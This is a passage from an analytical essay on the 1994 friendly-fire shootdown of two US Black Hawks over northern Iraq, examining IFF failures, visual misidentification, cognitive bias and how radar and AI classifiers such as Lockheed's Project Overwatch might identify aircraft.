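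If the brief friendly reply came from one of the Black Hawks, at least one helicopter had a valid key, and the lead pilot had chosen the right mode on an interrogator that could display the answer. That makes an intermittent fault more likely than a lasting one. Mountains could have blocked the signals at times, since the helicopters were flying low among them. But a radar lock also needs a clear line to the target, and the lead pilot had locked onto the contact before his first query. He also had a clear enough line to fire a radar-guided missile at the end, so terrain is a poor explanation for the last missing reply.

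Garbling is also plausible. A Mode I or II reply lasts about 20 microseconds, and a radio signal travels 300 metres in one microsecond. The query and the reply both travel the extra distance to the farther helicopter, so the two replies overlap unless that helicopter is about three kilometres farther from the fighter than the other. A Mode IV reply has only three pulses, so the difference in distance would have to be smaller for those replies to overlap. The overlap also depends on the direction of the receiver, which might explain why the AWACS could read replies that the fighters did not. Neither the board nor GAO could establish the cause.

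### How far a silence should move the odds

The pilots did not need to know why a friend might fail to reply, only how often it happened. The following example is illustrative. It keeps the invented failure rates used earlier, 10 per cent for a friend and 100 per cent for an enemy, but starts the two pilots further apart. The first pilot, who expects no friends, puts the chance that the contact is friendly at 2 per cent, and one silent query lowers this to 0.2 per cent. The second pilot, who knows the zone's history, starts at 95 per cent. For him the calculation is:

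(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 66 per cent

The 10 per cent must be the failure rate for the kind of friendly aircraft that might be there. Friendly aircraft in general may reply reliably while one group, such as helicopters with the wrong code, hardly ever gives a valid reply. The table gives the chance that the contact is friendly after one missing reply, for three failure rates.

| How often a friend fails to reply | Pilot who started at 2% | Pilot who started at 95% |
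|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 66% |
| 50% | 1% | 90% |
| 100% | 2% | 95% |

Repeating the query adds little when the cause of the silence is lasting. Suppose that, of the ten percentage points in the failure rate for friendly aircraft, eight come from lasting faults, such as a wrong key or a dead transponder, and two from temporary ones, such as a mountain in the way. About 8 per cent of friendly aircraft would then fail to reply five times in a row, and the second pilot's estimate that the aircraft is friendly would fall only from 66 per cent after the first silence to about 60 per cent after the fifth. If each failure were independent, his estimate would fall to about 0.02 per cent.

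A repeated query is more informative if it changes whatever might have caused the first silence. Switching from Mode I to Mode IV avoids the problem of a wrong Mode I code, a query from the wingman avoids a fault in the lead pilot's interrogator, and a query from closer in may avoid a mountain blocking the signal. The pilots did all of these, so the continued lack of a reply had some value as evidence. They did not switch to Mode II, as far as any account shows, or ask the AWACS whether its own interrogator was getting a reply.

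A year earlier, OTA's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* had argued that where the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is likely to be friendly, so a failure to respond "will probably not be justification to fire". The same reasoning applies to the pilot who starts with a 95 per cent probability that the aircraft is friendly.

The opposite assumption makes sense in some places. According to OTA's full study, *Who Goes There*, Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier during hostilities treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it is shown to be friendly or harmless, because a single attacker could disable the ship. Fighters defending a wide area, with other defences behind them, assume an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they have positive evidence that it is hostile. Northern Iraq was much more like the second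 case. The helicopters were threatening nothing and the fighters had time, so the missing reply gave the pilots good reason to take a closer look, as the rules required, but little reason to shoot.

### The one-second reply

On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that his first check had been negative in Mode I and positive in Mode IV. Nine days later, he told the board that the positive reply had lasted only a second and attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system. The statements are compatible, but the second adds a reason for disregarding the reply, and he gave it while under investigation.

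His view has some merit. He saw a friendly symbol for one second, against four or five seconds without one, and later queries produced no further friendly symbol. A pilot with good reason to think no friendly aircraft are nearby should also want more than a brief signal before changing his mind. And he queried again and flew down to look before firing, rather than relying on the missing reply alone.

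But the seconds should not count equally. A friend with a poor signal will reply only occasionally, whereas an enemy should never produce a valid Mode IV reply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a friend in mountains gives a brief reply followed by silence on one query in 20, and that an enemy seems to do so on one in 1,000 because of equipment error. The likelihood ratio is 50, which raises the first pilot's 2 per cent to about an even chance. If such errors are ten times as common, the ratio is 5 and the chance rises only to about 9 per cent, which is still far too high a chance of killing friends when there is no hurry.

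A false reply was possible because an interrogator's antenna leaks some energy to the sides, which can trigger transponders it isn't pointing at, and the wingman was flying nearby with a transponder. Some interrogators send an extra pulse to prevent this. But the lead pilot told the board that he had had no problems with his IFF, so he had no past false replies to make him suspect one.

If the pilot's equipment was unreliable enough to show a friend where there was none, it might also have failed to show one that was there. Calling the reply an anomaly therefore gave him reason to distrust the missing replies too, which he seems not to have recognized. He discounted the reply that contradicted his expectation but accepted the lack of a reply when it agreed with it. This looks like confirmation bias, although his testimony doesn't establish whether he explained the reply away at the time or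 only afterwards.

He could easily have passed the problem to someone else. According to Leveson and colleagues, his next radio call repeated the contact's location, altitude and heading. If he had added that he had briefly received a friendly Mode IV reply, the AWACS controllers would have had a specific reason to check for friendly aircraft at that spot.

### What Mode 5 changes

The United States and its NATO allies have since replaced Mode IV with Mode 5. Mode 5 shares several ideas with Mark XV, a planned successor to Mark XII that the Pentagon cancelled in 1990 because it was complex and expensive. According to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, Mark XV would have changed its codes automatically, perhaps every second, so that an enemy could not record a query and use it later. It would also have spread each pulse over a wide band of frequencies to make the signal harder to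 intercept or jam. Mode 5 likewise ties its codes to the time and spreads its signals. In its more advanced form, the transponder also reports the aircraft's position, which helps a pilot match a reply to a radar contact.

Most of these improvements protect against an enemy who imitates, exploits or jams the system, and no enemy interfered with it on 14 April. Mode 5 does not address the older causes of a missing reply, such as a broken transponder, missing keys or a mountain blocking the signal. Because the codes depend on the time, the clocks on both aircraft must also agree.

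Cost can also leave gaps in coverage. The military expected to need at least 17,000 Mark XV sets, and their price would have left some aircraft and vehicles without one and therefore unable to reply.

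## What the pilots saw, and why they saw Hinds

### The two passes

The lead pilot first saw a single helicopter when he was within five nautical miles of it. According to the accident board's reconstruction, which Eflein quotes, the helicopter was 120 to 200 feet above the ground in a valley. The pilot dropped below the hilltops at about 450 knots and passed about 1,000 feet to the left of the helicopter's path and 500 feet above it. As he began to climb and turn right, he noticed a second helicopter behind the first.

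He told GAO that his look lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds". He had stayed high as long as possible because he was worried about gunfire from the ground, hitting the terrain, and other aircraft. He therefore had to divide those few seconds between the helicopter and the valley he was flying through.

*Fratricide* (Owskey, 1996), a paper by an Air Force officer at the Army War College, puts the wingman about 2,000 feet to the right of the helicopters and 500 feet above them, though some accounts put him about 1,500 feet above. The wingman told GAO that he looked at the helicopters for two to three seconds and was not as close as the lead pilot had been.

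The two pilots made their passes on different helicopters. Eflein writes that the lead pilot did not get a good view of the trailing one because of his distance and speed, yet he reported two Hinds. The wingman made his pass on the trailing helicopter. Each pilot then shot at the helicopter the other had passed.

### How large a flag would have looked

The Black Hawks carried American flags on their doors and fuel tanks, among other places. Whether a pilot could have seen one depends on his distance from it. At the lead pilot's closest point the straight-line distance, or slant range, was:

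√(1,000² + 500²) ≈ 1,120 feet

The table applies the same calculation to both pilots. It assumes the wingman also flew at 450 knots, the helicopters flew at 130 knots, and each look ended as the pilot drew level with the helicopters. It also assumes the helicopter's body was 50 feet long and a flag measured three feet by two, though the flag's size is a guess. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree.

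| | Lead pilot | Wingman |
|---|---|---|
| Slant range when the look began | 2,000 to 2,400 feet | 2,300 to 2,600 feet |
| Slant range at the closest point | 1,120 feet | 2,060 feet |
| Apparent length of the helicopter at the closest point | 2.6 degrees | 1.4 degrees |
| Apparent size of a flag at the closest point | 9 by 6 arcminutes | 5 by 3 arcminutes |
| Speed at which the helicopter crossed his view | 28 degrees a second | 15 degrees a second |

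A person with normal eyesight can read letters as small as five arcminutes high on an optician's chart and can just make out details one arcminute across. At its largest, the flag looked a little bigger than those letters to the lead pilot, but its stripes were about half an arcminute wide, too narrow to see separately. For the first part of his look he was well behind the helicopter, so he saw the flag at a sharp angle. It reached five arcminutes in width only in the last two seconds, when the helicopter was moving rapidly across his view.

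These figures agree with Andrus's opinion, reprinted by GAO, that the pilots were unlikely to have been able to detect the markings at those speeds, heights and distances. With a flag twice as large, the wingman's view would still have been poor, roughly equal to the lead pilot's in the table.

The lead pilot also told GAO that he saw no Iraqi flag. He assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He could hardly have made out any flag, so he could learn little from not seeing an Iraqi one, but this meant he had seen nothing on either helicopter that showed its nationality.

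The helicopter as a whole was much easier to see than its flags. At the closest point, it looked about five times as wide as a full moon to the lead pilot and nearly three times as wide to the wingman. Distance can therefore explain why the pilots missed the flags, but it doesn't explain why they mistook a Black Hawk for a Hind.

### A Black Hawk with fuel tanks

An ordinary Black Hawk has smooth sides, but these two had short wings holding large external fuel tanks. A Hind also has short wings, and it carries weapons under them. Andrus and Eflein both attribute much of the mistake to this resemblance.

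| Feature | The Black Hawks on 14 April | An Iraqi Hind |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | Short wings with fuel tanks | Short wings with weapons |
| Colour | Dark green camouflage | Desert tan camouflage |
| Cockpit | Pilots side by side behind a broad windscreen | Two bubble canopies, one behind and above the other |
| Main rotor | Four blades | Five blades |
| Wheels | Fixed, with one under the tail | Retractable, with a nosewheel |
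| Length of body | About 50 feet | About 57 feet |

Most of these differences were of little use to a pilot approaching from behind and above. The cockpit is at the far end of the aircraft, the body hides much of the undercarriage, and the rotor blades blur as they turn. That left the outline, which was misleading, and the colour, which should have counted against a Hind.

But the lead pilot counted the colour in favour of a Hind. Eflein gives four grounds for the pilot's identification: the helicopters' location, their failure to answer his electronic queries, their camouflage and their silhouettes. The pilot evidently took camouflage as the mark of a military helicopter and did not ask whether it was the right camouflage for Iraq. Nobody had taught either pilot what colours the Iraqis used. The first two grounds have nothing to do with how the helicopters looked. The visual pass was supposed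 to check the conclusion that the pilots had drawn from the radar and the missing replies, but the lead pilot used that conclusion to interpret what he saw.

According to Andrus, neither pilot had received recent, adequate training in recognising aircraft by eye. Leveson and colleagues report that pilots practised on "beer shots", blurred pictures meant to resemble a glimpse from a fast aircraft. Few of the pictures showed Army helicopters, because F-15 pilots rarely met them at the heights they flew. The Army supplied the helicopter photographs and took them from the ground, where its own soldiers would be standing, but fighter pilots need to know what a helicopter looks like from above. None of the Black Hawks in the pictures had wing-mounted tanks.

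The pilots had never learned to recognize the helicopters from the angle at which they saw them on 14 April, and better eyesight would not have made up for that. Still, the lead pilot had some previous experience with Army helicopters, including Black Hawks, as Eflein notes, yet it never occurred to him that these might be Black Hawks.

The Air Force later replaced its slides and videos with computer-based training. GAO describes a further program, sent to all Air Combat Command units in January 1996. It addressed the missing view directly, since it was meant to show aircraft from many angles, in every configuration and paint scheme, and against various backgrounds.

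GAO mentions the accident board's film of an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk but does not say what it showed. The closest thing to a published result is Andrus's conclusion about the markings. A film can show how much detail was visible, but it is a poor test of whether a pilot would have recognised the aircraft, because everyone who watches it knows it shows a Black Hawk.

### How expectation changes what people see

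In 1949, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published the classic experiment on seeing what one expects, in *On the Perception of Incongruity*. They flashed five playing cards at each of 28 students and asked what each card was. One to four of the five had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. The flashes started at a hundredth of a second and grew longer, up to one second, until the student had named the card correctly twice in a row.

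Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card, whose colour was wrong for its suit. They recognised all the normal cards by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about one trick card in ten when shown it for a full second. At some point before recognising a trick card correctly, 27 of the 28 students confidently reported it as a normal one, changing either the colour to match the suit or the suit to match the colour. Half reported a compromise colour at least once, such as calling a red spade purple.

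The lead pilot had three or four seconds, far longer than any flash, but the students were looking at a still card and had nothing else to do. The result most relevant to his case is that students recognised trick cards much faster once they had already seen one. Learning that such cards existed was enough to help them. For the organisational reasons already described, the lead pilot had not learned that friendly helicopters might be in the zone ahead of him.

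In a later experiment, reported in *The Effects of Contextual Scenes on the Identification of Objects* (1975), Stephen Palmer showed people a scene such as a kitchen and then briefly flashed a single object. They named it correctly about 80 per cent of the time when it suited the scene, as a loaf of bread suits a kitchen, and about 40 per cent of the time when it did not. Some of the unsuitable objects were chosen because they looked like a suitable one, such as a mailbox, which has much the same outline as a loaf. A pilot who expects a Hind and meets a Black Hawk with fuel tanks is in a similar position to someone who sees the kitchen and then the mailbox.

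But a person who sees only a vague oblong in a kitchen may guess "loaf". Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson raised this objection in *Does Consistent Scene Context Facilitate Object Perception?* (1998). They had people choose between two objects that suited the scene equally well, so the scene could not help them guess. The advantage of a suitable scene then disappeared. On their account, the scene affected only what people reported, not how well they saw the objects.

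But their pictures were clear line drawings. Talia Brandman and Marius Peelen (2017) used photographs of objects so blurred that people could hardly identify them on their own, and recorded brain activity as people viewed them with and without their surroundings. When the surroundings were visible, activity in visual areas differed more reliably between animals and inanimate things, roughly a third of a second after the picture appeared. Context therefore seems to affect vision itself when the image is poor enough. The lead pilot had a large image, but he saw it briefly, from an unfamiliar angle and in motion, so his case falls somewhere between these two sets of experiments. The helicopter may have looked like a Hind to him, or he may have seen a helicopter with things on its sides and concluded that it was a Hind.

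His radio calls fit either reading. According to Owskey, he called "Hind", then "No, HIP", and then asked the wingman to "confirm Hind". A Hip is a Russian-built transport helicopter that Iraq also flew. Eflein reports that he later testified he was positive he had seen Hinds, but he was less certain when he made these calls. His doubt was only about which type of hostile helicopter he was looking at.

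### A guess good enough to name but not to shoot

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell two things apart and how much evidence they need before choosing one. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s from work on radar, and David Green and John Swets set it out in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966).

Suppose that a glimpse of a helicopter gives the pilot a single impression of how much it looks like a Hind, which he could put as a number. Black Hawks with tanks give numbers scattered around 0, and Hinds give numbers scattered around 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The gap of 1.5 is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the glimpse separates the two types. The scatters overlap, so some Black Hawks look more like Hinds than some Hinds do. The pilot has to choose a cut-off, above which he will say "Hind". The cut-off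 that minimises the expected cost of his mistakes is:

cut-off = d′/2 + ln(prior odds × cost ratio)/d′

The prior odds are the odds that the aircraft is friendly. The cost ratio is how many times worse it is to mistake a Black Hawk for a Hind than the reverse. The table uses invented numbers, including the 2 per cent chance of a friendly aircraft from the earlier examples.

| What the pilot believes and what is at stake | Cut-off | Black Hawks he calls Hinds | Hinds he calls Hinds |
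|---|---|---|---|
| Friend and enemy equally likely, both mistakes equally bad | 0.75 | 23% | 77% |
| 2% chance of a friend, both mistakes equally bad | −1.84 | 97% | over 99% |
| 2% chance of a friend, killing friends 1,000 times worse | 2.76 | 0.3% | 10% |

The pilot's eyesight is equally good in all three rows. In the second row he calls almost every helicopter a Hind. That is the right answer if he only has to name the most likely type, because given what he believes, even a helicopter that looks rather like a Black Hawk is probably a Hind. The third row uses the proper standard for firing. He almost never shoots a Black Hawk, but after a single glimpse he is sure of only one Hind in ten and would have to look again at the other nine.

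The rules of engagement made it easy to confuse the standard for naming an aircraft with the standard for firing on it. Eflein calls the rules status-based, meaning that a pilot could destroy an aircraft because of what it was, whatever it was doing. The wingman testified that once "the ID had said they were Hinds", the rules were straightforward and the pilots could attack, so the label was in effect permission to fire. The lead pilot knew that the standard was strict, since he testified that before shooting they had to confirm "they're definitely not friendlies, and they're positively hostile". But the procedure did not require him to ask, after he had said "Hind", whether he was sure enough to kill the people aboard.

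### Checking a belief by looking for agreement

Raymond Nickerson's review *Confirmation Bias* (1998) defines the term broadly enough to include seeing what one is looking for. The narrower and more familiar sense concerns which tests people choose and which results they take seriously once they hold a belief.

Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, is the usual example. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, each of which he would say fitted or didn't. Most thought of something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12. Wason said it fitted, and after a few more successes they announced their rule, which was wrong. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students gave it as their first answer. Trying 1,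 2, 3 would have shown the others at once that their guess was too narrow.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that testing cases one expects to fit is often a sensible strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the true rule is much broader than the guess. This is a fair defence of people in general, but it does little to defend the lead pilot, because his evidence also fitted more than his guess. A short-winged, camouflaged helicopter that did not answer his queries could have been a Hind or a Black Hawk with fuel tanks and the wrong code.

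Leveson and colleagues write that after seeing the helicopter he took out his "goody book", a set of aircraft pictures, compared the silhouettes and settled on Hind. This may be why he returned to Hind after saying "Hip". Looking it up was conscientious, but if the glimpse lasted under four seconds, he was comparing the pictures with his memory of a helicopter he already believed was Russian-built. Finding a picture that matches is like proposing 8, 10, 12 in Wason's 2-4-6 task. Looking for a friendly helicopter that matched equally well could have exposed the error, but his training had never shown him a Black Hawk with external fuel tanks.

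This stage of the error is probably the easiest to correct, because a pilot can follow a rule requiring him to name the friendly aircraft most like the one he thinks he has seen and say what rules it out. By contrast, he cannot decide to see a shape differently, and his standard of proof depends on beliefs others have given him.

### "Tally two"

The lead pilot asked for a second opinion, though published versions of his request differ slightly. Owskey gives it as "confirm Hind". A retired military pilot who posts as HackerF15E on the forum Air Warriors, and who has used the shootdown as a training case, gives it as "tally two Hinds, confirm?" and writes that the wingman heard a statement instead of a question. A pseudonymous post is weak evidence for the exact words, but its point is sound, because "confirm" can be a request or an announcement on a noisy radio.

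The wingman answered "tally two", which by his own account meant only that he could see two helicopters. He had not seen them well enough to identify them, but he did not say so and continued the attack. Leveson and colleagues blame part of the vagueness on a policy of keeping radio calls to a minimum, which led pilots to use clipped phrases and made them reluctant to ask what an unclear one meant. Rank may also have mattered. The wingman was the lead pilot's squadron commander and an instructor, so the lead pilot could reasonably have supposed that he would speak up if he had doubts.

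The accident board and the officer who first considered charges against the pilots both concluded that the lead pilot had reasonably taken "tally two" to mean two Hinds. The investigating officer at the wingman's Article 32 hearing, the military's equivalent of a preliminary hearing, relied instead on his finding that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered. GAO gives two grounds for this finding, apart from the wingman's experience. The wingman had said on a cockpit tape, to the accident board and at the hearing that the lead pilot overrode the request for confirmation. And the lead pilot, testifying under immunity, had begun to play down how much he needed the confirmation.

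The cockpit tape deserves more weight than the later statements. The wingman recorded it about 45 minutes after the shootdown, and the AWACS crew learned that two Black Hawks were missing about an hour after the shootdown. If both times are roughly right, he gave his version before he had any reason to defend himself. But he believed he had just shot down an enemy, so he probably wasn't trying hard to remember who confirmed what.

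Both findings can be true. The lead pilot may have already made up his mind and then taken the wingman's answer as agreement. If so, the answer only removed a last chance to stop.

Even a clear "two Hinds" from the wingman would have been much weaker confirmation than it sounded, because his belief came from the lead pilot. Eflein writes that the wingman also believed the helicopters were Hinds, because he saw nothing to make him doubt the lead pilot's identification. Seeing no reason for doubt is much easier than recognising a Hind, since a pilot looking from 2,000 feet for two or three seconds will see very little that could make him doubt anything.

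Experts looking at still images, with no time pressure, are open to the same influence. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints that he or she had judged to be a match in a real case some years earlier. A colleague described the pair as the FBI's well-known mistaken match from the Madrid train bombings investigation. Only one examiner still called it a match. Three said the prints definitely came from different people, and one could not tell. The sample was very small, and the story the examiners heard was unusually strong.

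The lead pilot could have got a more useful second look by asking his wingman "what are they?" before saying what he thought they were. The wingman would then have had to identify the helicopters himself, and the honest answer would have been that he did not know. Instead, the lead pilot named the type after glimpsing only one helicopter, and neither the wingman's "tally two" nor the AWACS controller's "Copy, Hinds" added any information about its type.

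### Haste and rivalry

The rival explanation is that the pilots wanted a kill. Officials of the operation told GAO that the usual competition between F-15 and F-16 pilots had grown more intense by April 1994. F-16s had made the only fighter shootdown of Operation Provide Comfort and all of those over Bosnia. Two more F-16s were due in the zone between 11:30 and 11:35, 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and the lead pilot fired at 11:30. The task force commander thought this was part of the reason for the hurry, and that the delay from bringing in their superiors would have ruined the pilots' chance. Snook, as Leveson and colleagues report, makes the broader point that peacetime pilots rarely get to fight at all.

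Other judgements were just as harsh. The accident board's senior legal adviser thought the pilots' attitude unnecessarily aggressive. The F-15 squadron's own operations officer said they had acted too hastily and should have asked more questions. Owskey's paper is subtitled *The Result of Undisciplined Aggressiveness*, although its analysis of the case begins with poor guidance and supervision from the command. The task force commander was not a neutral witness, since he received a letter of admonition and lost his command over the shootdown.

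The pilots had time for another pass. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone at 130 knots, and both pilots testified that they did not regard the helicopters as a threat. The Mission Director thought the F-15s had time to refuel and return, but another pass would have taken much less. When the lead pilot fired, he was about four nautical miles behind the trailing helicopter and flying 320 knots faster, so he could have drawn level with it again in 45 seconds. The wingman fired from about 9,000 feet, or 17 seconds away. He told GAO that, in hindsight, "We should have taken another pass", although he had felt comfortable with the decision when they made it.

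Motive can affect what a person sees as well as how fast he acts. In *See What You Want to See* (2006), Emily Balcetis and David Dunning briefly showed students a figure that could be read as the letter B or the number 13. The students had learned that a letter would get them orange juice and a number something foul, or the reverse, and they tended to see whichever one got them the juice. HackerF15E calls the shootdown a classic example of seeing what one wants to see.

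However, the same writer also describes mistakes that crews had nothing to gain from. He has known crews to take a Russian-built An-12 transport for an American C-130, and to begin their landing approach to a British aircraft carrier thinking it was their own ship. These crews saw what they expected, so a mistaken identification is not in itself evidence that the pilot was eager to shoot. Rivalry also doesn't easily explain everything the pilots did. The wingman already had a 1991 kill of an Mi-24, the Hind's official designation, to his credit, though The National Interest calls that kill contentious. The lead pilot consulted his book, asked for confirmation and queried the helicopters electronically once more before he fired.

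But expectation explains only why he said "Hind", not why he didn't wait for a clear answer to his question. A pilot can be quite sure of what he has seen and still take another 45 seconds when nobody is in danger, particularly if he has just changed his mind twice about the type. Haste, whatever the motive, better explains why both pilots stopped looking after one pass each.

More time would have helped only if the pilot had used it differently. If he had made a second pass at the same speed and distance, still looking for Hinds, he would have seen the same short wings with something hanging from them. He needed to fly closer or more slowly to read a flag, and he needed some reason to wonder whether the helicopter was friendly before he would notice its dark green paint.

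## How an AI identifies aircraft, and when its evidence is independent of the pilot's

A machine's answer might have given the lead pilot the reason for doubt he lacked, depending on what the machine measured. A program that counts rotor blades by radar and one that compares outlines in a picture can both display "Hind", but the radar program is much less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the pilot.

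### From a signal to a label

Programs of this kind, called classifiers, take measurements of an object and assign it to one of a fixed list of types. Engineers train a classifier on measurements of aircraft they have already identified, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the known identities. For each new contact, the classifier then gives every type on the list a score, and the scores usually add up to 100 per cent.

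A fighter can supply several kinds of data. Its receivers pick up the target's radio and radar transmissions. Its radar records how moving parts, such as engine fans and rotor blades, alter the echo. Cameras take pictures in visible or infrared light, and data links carry findings from other aircraft and ground stations. The fighter's computer combines these data into a track, a running record of one object's position, movement and probable identity. Except for any IFF replies in the track, the data don't require the target's cooperation, and they can be used to identify enemies as well as friends.

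The score is easy to misread, because it depends partly on how many examples of each type the engineers used. If the program's scores are accurate for the mix of aircraft it was trained on, the evidence in the measurement itself is:

likelihood ratio = odds in the score ÷ odds in the training examples

Suppose engineers train a program on nine Hinds for every Black Hawk, because pilots worry about Hinds. The program will give a contact a score of 90 per cent Hind even if its measurements fit both types equally well. Dividing the score's odds of 9 to 1 by the same odds in the training examples gives a ratio of 1, which means the measurements favour neither type. A pilot who takes the 90 per cent as strong evidence of a Hind is mistaken, because it reflects only the engineers' choice of examples.

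A basic classifier also divides 100 per cent of its confidence among the types on its list, even when the contact is something else. *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures* (2022) examines how to detect such unlisted targets from the radar echoes of their rotating blades. The researchers simulated helicopter-like targets with one, two, four or six blades, because thousands of labelled detections from real radars are hard to get. A Hind has five blades, so it would not have fitted any of the four classes.

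### Project Overwatch

The F-35 fighter is meant to fight from beyond visual range, so the pilot relies on software to turn signals into labelled symbols. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) describes how the aircraft identifies a transmitter. Receivers measure the incoming pulses, and a program looks for a match in the mission data file, a catalogue of known transmitters that analysts prepare before the flight.

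If the catalogue lacks the signal, the pilot gets no specific answer. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) gives an example from the F-35 patrols along NATO's eastern border after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, who then led the fighter wing, said that his pilots knew they were looking at an SA-20, a Russian-built air-defence missile system, and that intelligence also placed one there. The aircraft did not identify it, possibly because the SA-20's radar was using a wartime mode that nobody had recorded. The pilots were right and the catalogue was incomplete, so a machine's failure to confirm a pilot's identification does not always mean the pilot is wrong.

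Project Overwatch added a trained model to this system. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026), which builds the F-35, announced that it had flown the model at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters". Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) explains that in military use an emitter is normally a source of radio signals, such as a radar or a radio. The model ran on the aircraft's own computers. After the flight, engineers labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. The company paid for the work from its own research budget. Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* also describes a company-led demonstration in which the aircraft's software had to deal with a deliberately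 confusing situation.

A spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot received information from both the existing and new systems in the same format. The announcement calls the new system's identification an "independent Combat ID" but doesn't explain what it is independent of. If both systems use the same receivers, a signal that the receivers miss or distort can cause errors in both, so two matching symbols would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

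Lockheed Martin published no accuracy figures. It did not disclose how many types of emitter the model had learned, whether any of them were on aircraft, or how often the model misidentified an emitter or gave no answer. It also did not disclose how often the old and new systems made the same mistake, which a pilot with both answers on the display most needs to know.

The company emphasises speed because, it says, people have no time in combat to piece data together. That may be true of an F-35 near a missile battery, but the F-15 pilots over Iraq had plenty of time, and a faster answer would have helped them only if it was also more accurate. Retraining within minutes would not have helped them, because it improves only later flights, and the pilots shot down the helicopters during their first encounter on 14 April.

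### Two quiet helicopters

A model like Overwatch's would have had few signals to detect on 14 April. Radar emissions often reveal fighters and missile batteries, but neither a transport Black Hawk nor a Hind carries a radar for finding other aircraft. Both have voice radios and radio altimeters, but the altimeters point at the ground. The last call from the Black Hawks in the published chronology was at 10:54, nearly half an hour before the F-15s entered the zone. Silence is about equally likely from either type, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the model should not offer an identification.

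The Black Hawks did emit one useful signal, their transponder replies, which the AWACS was receiving from 11:23. The AWACS had also had IFF contact with them near the start of their flight, according to The Virginian-Pilot (1994), whose chronology comes from investigators' interviews and the AWACS tapes. Transponders send their replies in every direction, and *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* gives the frequency as 1.09 gigahertz for both military and civilian ones. A receiver on the F-15 tuned to that frequency might have picked up replies meant for the AWACS, even while the F-15's own queries were failing. Some of those replies would have contained the helicopters' Mode II codes, which, by GAO's account, were correct in the day's tasking order, so a program with that list of codes could have identified the individual aircraft.

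A listening receiver would have worked if the problem was in the F-15s' queries or settings. It would have been much less useful if mountains were blocking the signals or the two helicopters' replies were overlapping, since those problems would affect it too.

### Counting rotor blades by radar

When a radar wave bounces off something moving towards or away from the radar, its frequency shifts slightly. This Doppler effect lets a radar detect moving parts whose shapes it cannot resolve. Jet engines show up this way because their intakes reflect radar well and the spinning blades inside leave a pattern in the echo. The method identifies engines rather than aircraft, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, and it depends heavily on the angle of view.

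A helicopter's rotor produces a more distinctive radar signal. Each blade returns a brief, strong echo, or flash, when it is at right angles to the radar beam. *Probability of Helicopter Blade Flash Interception in Search Radar* (Berndt, Nel and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of flashes per turn for a rotor with N blades as N if N is even and 2N if N is odd. When N is even, opposite blades flash together. When N is odd, each blade flashes alone, once on the approaching side of the rotor and once on the receding side.

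A Black Hawk's four-blade rotor normally turns at 258 revolutions a minute and a Hind's five-blade rotor at 240, so the flash rates are:

Black Hawk: 4 × 258 ÷ 60 ≈ 17 a second

Hind: 2 × 5 × 240 ÷ 60 = 40 a second

This difference is much clearer than anything the pilots could see. However, *Doppler Signature Measurements of an Mi-24 Hind-D Helicopter at 92 GHz* (Wellman and Silvious, 1998) shows that it is less reliable than it seems. In the summer of 1996, US Army researchers chained a Hind to a concrete pad in Maryland, ran its engines at close to flying speed and pointed a radar at it from eight directions around the compass and once head-on. They received flashes from the main rotor only on the side where the blades were moving toward the radar, because each blade's rounded front edge reflected well and its sharp back edge did not. The rotor was also turning a little slower than normal,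 at 227 revolutions a minute.

| | Black Hawk | Hind |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor diameter | 16.4 m | 17.3 m |
| Speed of the blade tips | 221 m/s | 217 m/s |
| Flashes a second, both sides of the rotor visible | 17.2 | 40 |
| Flashes a second, approaching side only, normal speed | 17.2 | 20 |
| Flashes a second, approaching side only, at the speed measured in 1996 | 17.2 | 18.9 |

In the last row, the rates differ by only 1.7 flashes a second, so a radar would have to watch the helicopter for about 0.6 seconds (1 ÷ 1.7) to tell them apart. Fighter radars use wavelengths about nine times longer than the Army's test radar. The back edges of the blades may show up better at those wavelengths, but an engineer would want measurements before relying on this. The speed of the blade tips doesn't help tell helicopters apart, because aerodynamics keeps it between about 200 and 250 metres a second on almost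 every helicopter.

The F-15s' radars could probably have watched the contact for long enough to catch its flashes. Berndt and colleagues mainly study search radars, which sweep past a target and can miss the flashes altogether. A radar that stays on one target avoids this problem, and the lead pilot had locked onto the contact well before he looked at it. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656* puts him at 27,000 feet when he first detected it, 40 miles away. His radar was therefore pointing only about six degrees below level, close to the level view in the Army's test. The radar would also have had to send pulses fast enough to be sure of catching each flash. By the formula in Berndt and colleagues, a Black Hawk's flash lasts about 34 millionths of a second at a typical fighter-radar frequency, so this requires nearly 30,000 pulses a second, which fighter radars can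 send in some modes.

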